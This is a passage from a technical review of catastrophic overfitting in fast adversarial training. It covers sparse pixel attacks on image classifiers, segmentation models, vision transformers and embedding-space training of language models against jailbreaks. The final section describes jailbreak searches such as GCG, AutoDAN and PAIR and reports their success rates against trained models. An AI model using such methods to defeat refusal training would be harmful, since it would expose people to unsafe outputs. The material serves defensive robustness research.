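| Sparse-AutoAttack | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Accuracy is lowest at a fifth of the step, as Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli found for FGSM, but it falls by only six to eight points there. Some successful attacks lie along these lines, and Zhong and colleagues state more cautiously in their slides that interpolation cannot find all of them. But shrinking the perturbation lowers accuracy far less than Sparse-AutoAttack does, so overshooting, which the L-infinity explanation relies on, cannot be the main problem.

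Zhong and colleagues conclude from this that the one-step attack changes the wrong pixels. The test does not quite establish that, because it scales all 60 values together without changing their direction. An attack could change the right pixels but push their colours the wrong way, and shrinking it would not reveal the mistake. Searching for the best values while keeping the same 20 pixels would distinguish the two possibilities.

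They also compared locations directly. They counted the pixels where a one-step perturbation differs from one found by Sparse-AutoAttack, then divided by the pixel budget. The result is 2 if the two perturbations share no pixels. The measured values lay between 1.75 and 2, so for a budget of 20 pixels, the two perturbations shared at most about five. Two random choices of 20 pixels would share 0.4 on average, for a value of 1.98.

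This result is consistent with the location explanation, but the networks compared came from 20-step training, not from the one-step runs that failed. Also, low overlap indicates a bad choice of pixels only if good attacks tend to change the same pixels. Many different sets of 20 pixels may be enough to change a prediction, so two strong attacks with different random starts could also share few pixels.

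### Training with a larger pixel budget

If a one-step attack cannot find the right 20 pixels, letting it change more pixels should make it more likely to include them. *Sparse-PGD* already used this idea for 20-step training, following similar practice under L1. The table compares its 20-step TRADES results with the one-step results of Zhong and colleagues, who used the ordinary adversarial loss. All robust accuracies are for 20-pixel attacks.

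| Pixels changed in training | 20-step with TRADES, robust accuracy | One-step, robust accuracy | One-step, unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 34.0% | 0.0% | 77.5% |
| 40 | 39.7% | 0.0% | 70.2% |
| 80 | 54.5% | – | – |
| 120 | 61.7% | 0.0% | 32.5% |
| 160 | 60.2% | – | – |
| 200 | 55.5% | – | – |

Increasing the pixel budget sixfold nearly doubles robust accuracy when training uses 20 steps and TRADES. With one-step training and no TRADES, the same increase does not improve robustness, and accuracy on unaltered images falls by more than half.

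Zhong and colleagues found that training perturbations with a larger budget overlap more with those of a 20-pixel Sparse-AutoAttack. Part of this increase is due to chance, because a random set of 20 pixels covers 2% of any other set on average, and a random set of 120 covers 12%. It is also unclear how far the finding applies to one-step attacks, because the main text attributes the training perturbations to a one-step attack and the figure caption attributes them to a 20-step one.

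More varied attacks also help 20-step training. *Sparse-PGD* chooses at random between the projected and unprojected versions for each batch, which gave 61.7% with TRADES. The projected version alone gave 41.5%, the unprojected version alone gave 39.4%, and alternating between them every five epochs gave 51.5%. A network can apparently adapt to either version if trained on it for long enough.

### The rough-loss argument

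Better locations alone did not fix one-step training, so Zhong and colleagues looked for a second cause in the training loss. Their argument is about how the loss depends on the weights, whereas gradient alignment and most other measures of local linearity describe how it depends on the input.

The adversarial loss is the loss under the worst perturbation, and a small change in the weights can change which perturbation is worst. Suppose a network has one weight θ and an attacker has two options, A with loss 1 + θ and B with loss 1 − θ. The worst-case loss has gradient −1 when θ is below zero, where B gives the higher loss, and +1 when θ is above zero, where A does. The gradient therefore jumps by 2 at zero, even though each option's loss is smooth.

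Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on such jumps. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be two settings of the weights, δ₁ and δ₂ the worst perturbations for each, and L_ε the adversarial loss. Then:

‖∇L_ε(θ₁) − ∇L_ε(θ₂)‖ ≤ L_θθ ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ + L_θx ‖δ₁ − δ₂‖ + 4L_θ

Here L_θ limits how fast the network's outputs change with the weights. L_θθ and L_θx limit how fast the gradients of those outputs change with the weights and with the input. As the two settings approach each other, the first term vanishes but the others can remain. The second term grows with the distance between the two worst perturbations, and an L0 budget allows this distance to be large because an attack can switch to an entirely different set of pixels.

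The next table gives the greatest possible distance between two perturbations of a CIFAR-10 image under each budget that Zhong and colleagues compare, plus an added 20-pixel budget.

| Budget | L1 distance | L2 distance | L-infinity distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, 120 pixels | 720 | 26.8 | 1 |
| L0, 20 pixels | 120 | 11.0 | 1 |
| L1, radius 24 | 48 | 6.9 | 1 |
| L2, radius 0.5 | 55 | 1.0 | 1 |
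| L-infinity, radius 8/255 | 193 | 3.5 | 0.06 |

At 120 pixels, the L0 budget allows much larger L1 and L2 distances than the other budgets. Zhong and colleagues state that the L0 limit is always significantly larger than the others, but in L-infinity distance it ties with the L1 and L2 budgets. At 20 pixels, where one-step training fails just as completely, the L0 budget allows a smaller L1 distance than the L-infinity budget does. The ranking therefore depends on which distance is measured and on using the larger training budget.

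A more basic limitation is that the theorem only gives an upper bound, which allows large jumps under L0 but doesn't show that they happen. The bound is also loose, since the term 4L_θ remains even when δ₁ and δ₂ are identical, where a smooth network has no jump. The constants L_θ and L_θx also depend on the network, so a larger distance in one budget doesn't necessarily mean a larger bound.

Zhong and colleagues trained networks with one-step attacks under L0 and three other norms, then calculated the largest eigenvalues of the Hessian of the adversarial loss with respect to the weights. These eigenvalues measure how sharply the loss curves in its steepest directions, and they were much larger for the L0 network than for the others. The researchers also moved the weights a short way in two directions and plotted the loss. It reached about 60 under L0 with a training budget of only one pixel,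 but stayed near 2 or below under the other three norms.

However, of the four networks, only the L0 one had collapsed. Its rough loss surface could be a result of the collapse rather than its cause. The same ambiguity arises under L-infinity, where gradient alignment falls in the same epoch as robustness. Comparing the L0 network with collapsed L-infinity and L2 networks would show whether the L0 budget itself makes the loss surface rougher.

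During training, Sparse-PGD normally stops perturbing an image once the network misclassifies it. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (Zhong, Huang and Liu, 2025), an earlier version of the same study, reports that 20-step training also collapses without this early stopping. This collapse is harder to attribute to a weak attack alone, because letting the attack continue should make it stronger. Perturbations that go far past the point of misclassification produce larger losses and gradients, which fits the view that a rough loss destabilizes training.

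The experiment still does not isolate roughness, because early stopping also gives each image a different number of steps, which makes the training perturbations more varied. The random choice between the two versions of Sparse-PGD shows that variety matters for 20-step training. *Sparse-PGD* also describes ordinary 20-step training as relatively unstable without TRADES.

### Smoothing the loss

Zhong and colleagues' remedy, Fast-LS-l0, keeps the one-step attack and changes the loss. It combines soft labels, a loss that mixes unaltered and perturbed images, and added noise.

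A soft label spreads some of the target probability over the other classes. The simplest kind, label smoothing, might assign 90% to the correct class and divide the rest equally. Self-adaptive training instead builds the label partly from the network's own earlier predictions. Zhong and colleagues prove that the adversarial loss changes by at most a constant times the change in the network's weights. This constant is 2L_θ multiplied by the total probability that the label assigns to classes whose predicted probability rises. That total can be 1 with an ordinary label but must be lower with a soft label, because the predicted probabilities cannot all rise at once. But the guaranteed improvement is small. With ten classes and 90% assigned to the correct one, label smoothing lowers the constant from 2L_θ to 1.98L_θ in the worst case.

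The mixed loss has a simpler justification. It takes the form

(1 − a) · loss on the unaltered image + a · loss on the perturbed image

The first part involves no attack, so a change in the worst perturbation cannot make its gradient jump. Any jump comes from the second part and is proportional to a, so setting a to one half halves the jump.

The ablation shows how little most of these changes achieve separately. All results are for 20-pixel attacks on CIFAR-10, under Sparse-AutoAttack.

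| Training method | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| One step, ordinary loss | 0.0% |
| One step, label smoothing | 0.0% |
| One step, added noise | 0.3% |
| One step, mixed loss | 2.6% |
| One step, TRADES | 31.0% |
| One step, Fast-LS-l0 | 63.0% |
| 20 steps, TRADES | 61.7% |
| Best multi-step model | 65.5% |

With the right loss, single-step training matches 20-step TRADES training and comes within 2.5 points of the best multi-step model. The one-step attack must therefore provide useful training examples even though it chooses pixels poorly. This is better evidence that the loss matters than the Hessian comparison, because the researchers changed the loss and saw the outcome change.

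The results are weaker evidence that smoothness is what matters. Label smoothing and the mixed loss both provably lower a bound, yet each barely helps on its own. TRADES does much better than the mixed loss, although both include unaltered images. The two losses differ mainly in the target for the perturbed image, which is the correct label in the mixed loss and the network's own output for the unaltered image in TRADES.

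That target can act as a soft label, as the smoothing argument requires, but it also removes the benefit of inferring the label from the perturbation. The ordinary loss can be lowered by classifying perturbed images more accurately than unaltered ones. TRADES penalizes the difference between the network's outputs for the two images, and so does NuAT, the only borrowed remedy that worked well. One could distinguish the two explanations by training with soft labels that are equally smooth but do not depend on the network's output for the unaltered image.

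## Semantic segmentation and other tasks

Almost all the evidence on catastrophic overfitting so far comes from convolutional networks that give each image a single label. Semantic segmentation gives every pixel its own label, such as "road" or "bird". Several segmentation models trained with one to three attack steps look robust under weak attacks but fail under strong ones. But no published training curve seems to show such a model losing robustness it once had, and at least some of these models probably never had any. The best evidence of catastrophic overfitting outside convolutional networks comes from vision transformers, also in image classification.

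### One perturbation, many predictions

A segmentation loss averages the classification losses of all the pixels in an image, often more than 100,000, and an attacker uses a single perturbation to get as many of them as possible misclassified. The simplest measure of the damage is pixel accuracy, the share of pixels labelled correctly, but it depends mostly on large regions. In PASCAL VOC, a standard photo dataset with 20 object classes, 74% of the validation pixels are background. A model that labelled every pixel as background would therefore keep 74% accuracy under any attack, much like the constant classifiers on SVHN.

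Such a model gets a low mean intersection over union (mIoU). The score for each class is the overlap between the pixels that belong to the class and the pixels the model assigns to it, divided by their union. The mIoU is the average of these scores. The all-background model would score 74% for background and zero for the other 20 classes, which gives an mIoU of 3.5%.

The usual mIoU pools the pixels of all test images, which can hide failures on small objects. Suppose a model finds all 9,000 pixels of a bird in one image and misses a 100-pixel bird in another. The pooled score for birds is 98.9%, but the average of the two images' scores is 50%. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation* (Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity, 2024) found a similar gap in one of the most robust published models. Under the paper's attacks, the model's mIoU on PASCAL VOC was 32.8% when pooled and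 13.2% when averaged image by image.

Attacks on segmentation models also need a loss other than cross-entropy. With two classes, the gradient of a pixel's cross-entropy loss with respect to the network's outputs has length √2 (1 − p), where p is the probability of the correct class. A pixel that is already wrong, with p = 0.01, therefore has about ten times as much influence on the attack as a correct pixel with p = 0.9, so most of the step goes into making wrong pixels more wrong.

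Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) built the SegPGD attack to fix this. It gives correctly classified pixels a weight of 1 − λ and misclassified pixels a weight of λ. At step t of T, λ is (t − 1)/(2T), so in a ten-step attack it rises from 0 to 0.45. Ignoring misclassified pixels throughout the attack works less well because some of them become correctly classified again.

Croce, Singh and Hein (2023), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, combined three attacks into an ensemble called SEA. Two ignore pixels that are already misclassified, and one of these also gives rare classes more weight. The third uses a loss whose gradient vanishes as a pixel becomes confidently misclassified. Each attack runs for 300 steps, starting at twice the allowed radius and then reducing it. SEA has no gradient-free attack, so it can overstate the robustness of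 a model with gradient masking, the problem that random search revealed under L0.

### Models that fail under longer attacks

Gu and colleagues trained PSPNet, a common segmentation network, with three or seven attack steps at a radius of 0.03 (about 8/255). The table gives mIoU on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes with 19 classes.

| Evaluation attack | Ordinary training | PGD-3 training | SegPGD-3 training | PGD-7 training |
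|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.98% | 71.28% | 71.01% | 69.85% |
| PGD-10 | 0.96% | 28.79% | 33.52% | 26.00% |
| PGD-20 | 0.61% | 17.30% | 25.23% | 24.75% |
| PGD-40 | 0.42% | 9.29% | 19.22% | 23.86% |
| PGD-100 | 0.27% | 3.95% | 13.04% | 22.80% |

Under PGD-10, the model trained with three-step PGD looks slightly better than the one trained with seven steps. After 100 attack steps its score is close to zero, although it scores 57.5% under FGSM. FGSM is a very poor test here, since even the undefended network scores 43.8%. The gradual decline also differs from the CIFAR-10 collapse that Pan recorded, where ten steps were enough to bring accuracy close to zero. It suggests that attacks make slow progress on this model, but we cannot tell from these final scores whether an earlier checkpoint was more robust.

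The seven-step result may also be too high. Gu and colleagues left half of each training batch unaltered. So did Xu and colleagues, whose earlier method, DDC-AT, also seemed robust. Halmosi and colleagues tested DDC-AT checkpoints and their own retrained SegPGD models with ten attacks at 8/255, keeping the most damaging result for each image. They also trained versions on adversarial images only. The results for PSPNet on Cityscapes follow.

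| Training attack | Adversarial share of batch | Pixel accuracy, unaltered | Pixel accuracy, attacked | mIoU, unaltered | mIoU, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 93.09% | 0.00% | 66.28% | 0.00% |
| DDC-AT | 50% | 92.80% | 0.01% | 63.90% | 0.01% |
| PGD-3 | 50% | 92.52% | 0.03% | 61.85% | 0.04% |
| SegPGD | 50% | 91.77% | 0.01% | 59.71% | 0.01% |
| PGD-3 | 100% | 83.83% | 51.45% | 32.74% | 16.37% |
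| SegPGD | 100% | 83.32% | 69.84% | 31.19% | 20.29% |

Training with the same three-step attack gives no robustness when half the batch is unaltered but a fair amount when the whole batch is attacked, so too few attack steps cannot fully explain the failures. The choice of evaluation attack matters just as much. On a second network, DeepLabv3, DDC-AT had an image-by-image mIoU of 49.6% on unaltered images, 45.3% under one of the ten attacks, and 0.02% under all ten.

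The half-adversarial models perform almost as well on unaltered images as the undefended one. This would be expected if they had never become robust, but collapse can also leave a network with high accuracy on unaltered images, as in Pan's runs. Without earlier checkpoints to show that they were once robust, these models do not count as cases of collapse.

### More training produces robustness

Croce and colleagues provide better evidence about what happens over time because they varied the length of training. They used a radius of 4/255 and either two or five PGD steps, starting some networks from an ordinary ImageNet classifier and others from a robust one. The table shows UPerNet's pixel accuracy under the SEA attack. ADE20K is a harder dataset with 150 classes.

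| Dataset | Starting classifier | Steps | Epochs | Unaltered images | SEA at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC | ordinary | 2 | 50 | 93.4% | 2.6% |
| PASCAL VOC | ordinary | 2 | 300 | 93.1% | 86.5% |
| PASCAL VOC | robust | 2 | 50 | 92.9% | 86.7% |
| PASCAL VOC | ordinary | 5 | 50 | 91.9% | 86.7% |
| ADE20K | ordinary | 2 | 128 | 73.4% | 0.4% |
| ADE20K | robust | 2 | 128 | 72.0% | 45.9% |
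| ADE20K | ordinary | 5 | 128 | 68.0% | 52.2% |

On PASCAL VOC, the two-step model had almost no robustness after 50 epochs, but a 300-epoch run produced a robust one. This is the reverse of delayed collapse, in which a method works in a short run and fails in a longer one. Two-step training also did not destroy the robustness of networks that were robust at the start, so the 50-epoch model most likely never became robust.

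That conclusion is not certain, because the 300-epoch run was not a continuation of the short one. The longer run's learning rate rose over 30 epochs instead of five and then fell more slowly, so the short run could in principle have gained robustness and lost it again. For ADE20K, there is no second, longer run to compare. The two-step ADE20K model was not robust even at 1/255, a quarter of its training radius, with pixel accuracy of 9.9% under SegPGD and 0.8% under SEA.

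A better attack loss did not clearly solve the training problem. Croce and colleagues trained with their new attack losses and saw no improvement over cross-entropy. Halmosi and colleagues got better results with SegPGD than with PGD-3 when they trained only on adversarial images, but changing the share of adversarial images made a much larger difference than changing the attack.

### The closest case in segmentation

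Wiens and Hammer (2022), in *Single-step Adversarial Training for Semantic Segmentation*, trained PSPNet with FGSM at a radius of 0.03 on Cityscapes and PASCAL VOC. Each training image was equally likely to be attacked or left unaltered. They then attacked the trained models with FGSM at radii from 0 to 0.04. The models did best at 0 and 0.03, the two radii used in training, and worse in between. Under a ten-step attack, their mIoU fell very fast as the radius grew, as it did for the undefended networks.

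FGSM moves an image in the same direction at every radius, so this experiment resembles the one in which Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli found a low-accuracy region partway along the step. The second and third marks of collapse are at least roughly present, and Wiens and Hammer interpret the result as catastrophic overfitting. But their curves are plotted against attack radius, not epoch, so a network that developed this dip at the very start of training and was never robust would produce the same curves.

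Choosing the step length at random between 0 and 0.03 made the models considerably more robust to the ten-step attack, which suggests that the fixed length was part of the problem. Wiens and Hammer also calculate a length for each image. For every pixel they take the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. With ḡ as the average margin over all pixels, the step length is

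ε = ḡ / ‖∇ḡ‖₁

If the margin were linear, this step would bring its average to zero. For example, an average margin of 2 and a gradient whose absolute values sum to 100 give a step of 0.02. On Cityscapes, the method added 12% to the time of ordinary training, while three-step training added 46%. The two methods gave similar robustness under the ten-step attack.

A ten-step attack is not enough to establish that either model is robust. Gu and colleagues tested a PSPNet model with three-step training on the same dataset, and its score fell from 28.79% under PGD-10 to 3.95% under PGD-100. Wiens and Hammer also trained on an equal mix of unaltered and attacked images, and every model trained that way in the later ten-attack evaluation had almost no robustness. Their method may match three-step training only because neither produces a robust model.

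### Vision transformers

A vision transformer divides an image into patches and uses attention to combine information across them. In *Blacksmith*, Salmani, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2023) trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 under an L-infinity budget. They report that every fast method they tried led to catastrophic overfitting, and that PGD-2 training sometimes did too.

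The methods that failed included N-FGSM, a noisy one-step method that *Make Some Noise* (de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues, 2022) proposed to prevent collapse at large radii. It collapsed at epoch 8 when used to train the transformer on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, although it had not collapsed in 30-epoch runs with a ResNet-18 at 16/255. Salmani and colleagues considered two learning-rate schedules and used the better one for each method, so an unsuitable schedule is not an obvious explanation.

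To follow the collapse inside the network, they also attacked a batch of images with PGD-30 and measured how far the attack moved the outputs of the middle layer and the last transformer layer. The second distance divided by the first measures how much the later half of the network amplifies the disturbance. Under N-FGSM training, this ratio jumped at epoch 8, when the collapse occurred, and stayed high. It was lower under PGD-10 training than under PGD-2 or N-FGSM training. The jump shows when the network changed and that part of the change was in the later layers, but it could as easily be a consequence of the collapse as a cause.

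Their remedy, Blacksmith, randomly chooses one of two updates for each batch. One is ordinary FGSM training of the whole network. The other computes a PGD-2 attack using only the first half of the layers plus one more, whose output goes straight to the final classifier, and then updates only the first half. This works because all the layers of a vision transformer have inputs and outputs of the same shape. The shortened two-step attack takes about as much compute as a one-step attack on the full network. Blacksmith did not collapse, and it was about as robust as PGD-2 training. As in the mixed schedules for convolutional networks, a limited number of two-step examples was enough to prevent collapse.

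*SORA* reports different results for a small vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and PathMNIST, a set of tissue images. It tracked PertAlign, a measure that is near 1 when the loss is only slightly distorted. PertAlign stayed close to 1 for the transformer but could drop to about 0.7 for residual networks. *SORA* also cites earlier findings by Lin and colleagues that transformers are less prone to collapse.

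Both results can be correct, since the experiments may differ in transformer size, radius or schedule. Salmani and colleagues report losses of robustness, which are more direct evidence than an alignment measure. Their results show that collapse can occur without convolutions. It is still unknown whether transformers are more or less vulnerable than convolutional networks under equal conditions.

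### Speech, graphs and reinforcement learning

Outside image tasks, the evidence is too limited to identify a collapse. The closest sign comes from speaker recognition, the task of identifying who is talking. In *Study of Pre-processing Defenses against Adversarial Attacks on State-of-the-art Speaker Recognition Systems* (2021), FGSM training at a radius of 0.1 produced a model that did better on attacked speech than on unaltered speech. One-step L0 training had the same effect on images. But the study reports no scores from earlier in training, and PGD training failed to converge at radii above 0.01, so the larger radii may have been too hard. *Adversarial Attack and Defense Strategies for Deep Speaker Recognition Systems* (2020) found FGSM training to be the weakest defence it compared, but it also reports only final scores.

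Two other failures have been described in terms similar to catastrophic overfitting, but they are different problems. *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* (2023) describes "overfitting" in networks that classify the nodes of a graph, but those networks were almost perfectly robust to several attacks, including ones they had not been trained on. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, *Online Robustness Training for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that adversarial training can prevent a deep Q-learning agent from learning to play a game at all, in which case the agent has no robustness to lose.

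## Embedding-space training of language models

The only direct evidence so far of catastrophic overfitting in a language model is a few lines in an appendix to *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026). Elimadi trained a model with a one-step attack on its input embeddings. The model resisted that attack but failed completely against a ten-step one. Most embedding-space training methods use five to sixteen steps, and researchers usually test them with adversarial text, which cannot show whether a collapse has occurred.

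### Why training moved from text to vectors

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and converts each token into a vector, its embedding. It computes everything else from these vectors. Companies train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply anyway. Adversarial training against jailbreaks needs a steady supply of them, but finding them is slow because an attacker has to choose whole tokens. GPT-2's vocabulary contains 50,257 tokens, so about 10⁴⁷ ten-token suffixes could be added to a single request. A gradient gives a direction in which to move an embedding, but almost no point in that direction corresponds to a real token.

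The best-known automated search, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), uses gradients to shortlist replacement tokens, then runs the model on hundreds of candidates at every step. R2D2, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains on suffixes from this search. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues (2024) instead attack the embeddings directly, which allows ordinary gradient steps. They compared the computation required by R2D2 and their own two methods, CAT and CAPO.

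| | R2D2 | CAT | CAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward and backward passes per adversarial example | 2,570 | 20 | 20 |
| Passes in the whole training run | 165,632,000 | 234,000 | 552,960 |
| Seconds per weight update (Mistral-7B) | 1,568 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

The reported saving is a factor of at least 299, with a ratio of 299 for CAPO and about 708 for CAT. Part of the difference in time per update comes from R2D2's batches, which are four times as large.

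FreeLB and SMART, both from 2020, perturbed the embeddings of encoder models such as BERT, which mostly classify text, long before researchers worried about jailbreaks. According to *How Does Adversarial Fine-Tuning Benefit BERT?* (2021), most of this work used a single attack step, or a few in FreeLB's case, because the aim was better accuracy on ordinary text. A collapse could easily have gone unnoticed, since these models didn't need to resist strong attacks. In most of that paper's own experiments, 20-step training worked better than one-step training with a random start, but the difference was too modest to indicate a collapse. Some encoder methods also penalized differences between the model's outputs for original and perturbed text, as *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models* (2022) explains. Similar penalties were among the few remedies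 that worked for one-step L0 training on images.

### CAT and CAPO

CAT, short for continuous adversarial training, uses harmful requests that each come with a harmful answer ŷ and a safe answer y. The safe answer is always the same short refusal. For each request x, training proceeds as follows:

1. Look up the embeddings E(x) and start with a perturbation δ, which has one vector δᵢ for each token.
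2. Take ten steps that make the harmful answer more likely: δ ← δ + α · sign(∇ log p(ŷ | E(x) + δ)). Shorten any δᵢ whose length exceeds the radius ε.
3. Update the model's weights to lower the loss below, where q is an ordinary question and a is a good answer to it.

−½ log p(y | E(x) + δ) + ½ log p(ŷ | E(x) + δ) − log p(a | q)

The first term makes the refusal more likely under attack, and the second makes the harmful answer less likely. The third preserves usefulness, using seven ordinary examples for every harmful one. Without a cut-off, the second term could fall indefinitely, because the logarithm of a probability has no lower bound. Xhonneux and colleagues found that when training lowered this term too far, models stopped answering harmless requests. They added cut-offs to the first two terms, beyond which further improvement counts only a thousandth as much.

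In image training, the attack usually maximizes the same loss that the weight update minimizes. In CAT, the attack maximizes only the probability of ŷ, while part of the training loss depends on y. Even an attack that fully maximized the probability of ŷ would therefore not always find the perturbation with the highest training loss.

The radius is a fraction of the average length of the model's token embeddings. Xhonneux and colleagues used 0.05 for Llama 2 and Mistral and 0.075 for Zephyr. For Gemma and Phi-3, their main text gives 0.1 but their appendix lists 0.3 for CAT, so the radius they used for those two models is uncertain.

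Although they measure each δᵢ in the L2 norm, the budget as a whole partly resembles an L-infinity budget, because every token has its own limit. If the loss is linear and gᵢ is its gradient at token i, the steepest step is

δᵢ = ε · gᵢ / ‖gᵢ‖₂

Every token with a nonzero gradient moves by the full ε, however small its gradient is. If a prompt has two tokens whose gradients have lengths 1 and 0.01, the second contributes half of the step's squared length but only about 1% of the predicted rise in loss. With n tokens, the whole perturbation has length ε√n, or 10ε for a prompt of 100 tokens. The relative stability of L2 training on images is therefore weak evidence that embedding-space training will be equally stable.

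CAPO, or continuous adversarial preference optimisation, uses the same attack but no ordinary conversations. It compares the trained model p with a frozen copy of the original model, p₀:

h = log [p(y | E(x) + δ) / p₀(y | x)] − log [p(ŷ | E(x) + δ) / p₀(ŷ | x)]

loss = (h − 1/(2β))²

With β = 0.25, the loss is lowest at h = 2. Suppose the original model, without an attack, gives the refusal a log-probability of −10 and the harmful answer −12, a difference of 2. The trained model should then reach a difference of 4 under attack, which makes the ratio of the refusal's probability to the harmful answer's e², or about 7.4, times as large. The loss rises again beyond this target, so training doesn't keep pushing the model further away from the harmful answer. Only the trained model is attacked, because Xhonneux and colleagues found that attacking the frozen copy as well made training unstable.

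### Perturbing hidden layers

Latent adversarial training perturbs the vectors inside the network, after one or more layers have processed the embeddings. Casper and colleagues developed it in 2024 with attacks that raised the ordinary loss. Later that year, *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* introduced a targeted version, which steers the perturbation towards particular harmful behaviours.

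Let f be the part of the network before the perturbation and g the part after it. In the version that *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) uses as a baseline, the objective is

min over θ, max over δ of ℓ(g(f(x) + δ), y) − ℓ(g(f(x) + δ), ŷ)

Here the attack and the training do share an objective. The attack takes 16 steps within an L2 radius of 6.0 and perturbs the embeddings as well as layers 8, 16 and 24.

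Other experiments perturb only one layer. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) compared two Llama 2 models, one trained with perturbed embeddings and the other with perturbations at the fourth layer, which Casper and colleagues had found to work best. He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, turned language models into text classifiers and tried several layers and radii for each. The best settings were layer 4 with a radius of 1.0 for Llama 3.1 8B and layer 8 with a radius of 1.5 for Qwen 2.5 3B. Radii at different layers are hard to compare, because the same distance can have a very different effect on the output.

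The latent baseline of He and colleagues takes eight steps of ε/5. The total, 1.6ε, is less than the 2ε that an attack with a random start may need.

### Weakness to text attacks is not collapse

A model trained on perturbed vectors may still fail against adversarial text, because the two attackers have different budgets. If two token embeddings of average length are perpendicular, the distance between them is 1.41 times that length. This is 14 to 28 times the perturbation radius when ε is between 0.05 and 0.1, so swapping one token for another would normally exceed the continuous budget. A suffix also adds tokens, while a perturbation only changes existing ones. Almost none of the vectors within the continuous budget correspond to text. The results of text attacks therefore cannot establish whether a model resists the strongest perturbation within its training budget.

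Xhonneux and colleagues tested their models on 40 harmful requests with three text attacks: GCG, AutoDAN (a genetic search for readable prompts) and PAIR (in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request). The table shows how often the attacks succeeded and what share of 40 harmless requests each model answered.

| Model | Training | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | Harmless requests answered |
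|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | none | 25% | 12.5% | 40% | 97.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | CAT | 5% | 2.5% | 40% | 65% |
| Phi-3-mini | CAPO | 0% | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| Mistral-7B | none | 87.5% | 65% | 90% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | CAT | 17.5% | 0% | 77.5% | 100% |
| Gemma 2B | none | 70% | 12.5% | 27.5% | 100% |
| Gemma 2B | CAT | 5% | 5% | 15% | 100% |

CAT made Mistral much more resistant to two of the attacks but hardly helped against PAIR. The simplest explanation is that PAIR rewrites requests in ways that small changes to their embedding vectors do not cover.

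He and colleagues found an even larger gap on a task with inputs of 12 to 20 tokens, where a ten-token suffix is a big change. GCG succeeded against 88% of inputs after latent training of Pythia-1.4B, and against 4% after R2D2 training on adversarial text. On IMDB film reviews, which are much longer, GCG succeeded against 14% of inputs after latent training and 19% after R2D2. A mismatch between budgets would make latent training work better on long inputs, but a collapse that depended only on the training attack would not obviously do so.

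### The one-step collapse

Elimadi mainly asked whether adversarial training makes a language model easier to reverse-engineer. Elimadi first trained models from scratch on 9.9 billion tokens of web text, one of them with a one-step attack on the embeddings. That model had a loss of 1.20 under the one-step attack and 24.70 under a ten-step attack. Elimadi called this catastrophic overfitting and switched to ten-step training.

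The loss here is the average negative log-probability of the correct next token, in nats (units of the natural logarithm). Guessing uniformly among 50,257 tokens would give a loss of 10.8. The loss of 24.70 means that the ten-step attack made the model confidently wrong, so that it typically gave the correct token a probability of about one in 50 billion.

The loss of 1.20 is also suspiciously low. Models the size of GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) usually reach about 3 nats on ordinary web text. If Elimadi's model was that size, it predicted attacked text far better than such models predict unaltered text. The attack computes its gradient from the correct next tokens, so it may have leaked them to the model, as one-step L0 attacks on images appear to leak the correct labels.

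The model shows two of the four marks of collapse, success against the training attack and failure against a stronger one. The other two are unknown because Elimadi gives no training curve and no result from an earlier checkpoint. The appendix also omits the radius used in this run. If the ten-step attack used a larger radius than the training attack, that would explain part of the difference, although a gap of 23.5 nats would be hard to explain that way.

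For the main experiments, Elimadi continued training the original GPT-2 Small on a billion tokens, using an attack with ten steps of ε/4 from a random start. The next table shows how much the ten-step attack raised the loss of each final model, and how much less a one-step attack raised it. The last column is calculated from these two figures, assuming the ten-step attack was always stronger.

| Training radius | Weight of the adversarial loss | Rise in loss, ten steps | Shortfall of one step | Share of the rise that one step achieves |
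|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | – | 1.642 | 0.907 | 45% |
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.655 | 0.153 | 77% |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.494 | 0.087 | 82% |
| 0.075 | 0.2 | 0.556 | 0.104 | 81% |
| 0.075 | 0.5 | 0.413 | 0.057 | 86% |
| 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.495 | 0.079 | 84% |
| 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.362 | 0.041 | 89% |

Ten-step training made the one-step attack nearly as effective as the ten-step one, as expected if the loss had become more linear within the budget. In the collapsed model, the two attacks differed by 23.5 nats. The models trained with ten steps clearly avoided the one-step failure. But the strongest attack in the table is the one Elimadi trained on, so the results do not rule out a failure against 50 or 100 steps.

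### Stronger attacks and shorter training

Xhonneux and colleagues ran a stronger continuous attack within the training radius as a sanity check. They attacked their Phi-3 and Gemma models for 100 steps, ten times as many as in training, and measured the loss on the harmful answer, which is higher when the attack has made less progress. The models trained with CAT and CAPO were more robust than the original models, even though the attack on the original models had a radius of only 0.05.

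This is the best available evidence that ten-step embedding training can avoid collapse, since a collapsed model should fail against an attack with more steps. The evidence covers only the final versions of two small models, and Xhonneux and colleagues mention no restarts or alternative step sizes. The test also measures the probability of one prepared answer, although a model could comply with the request in different words.

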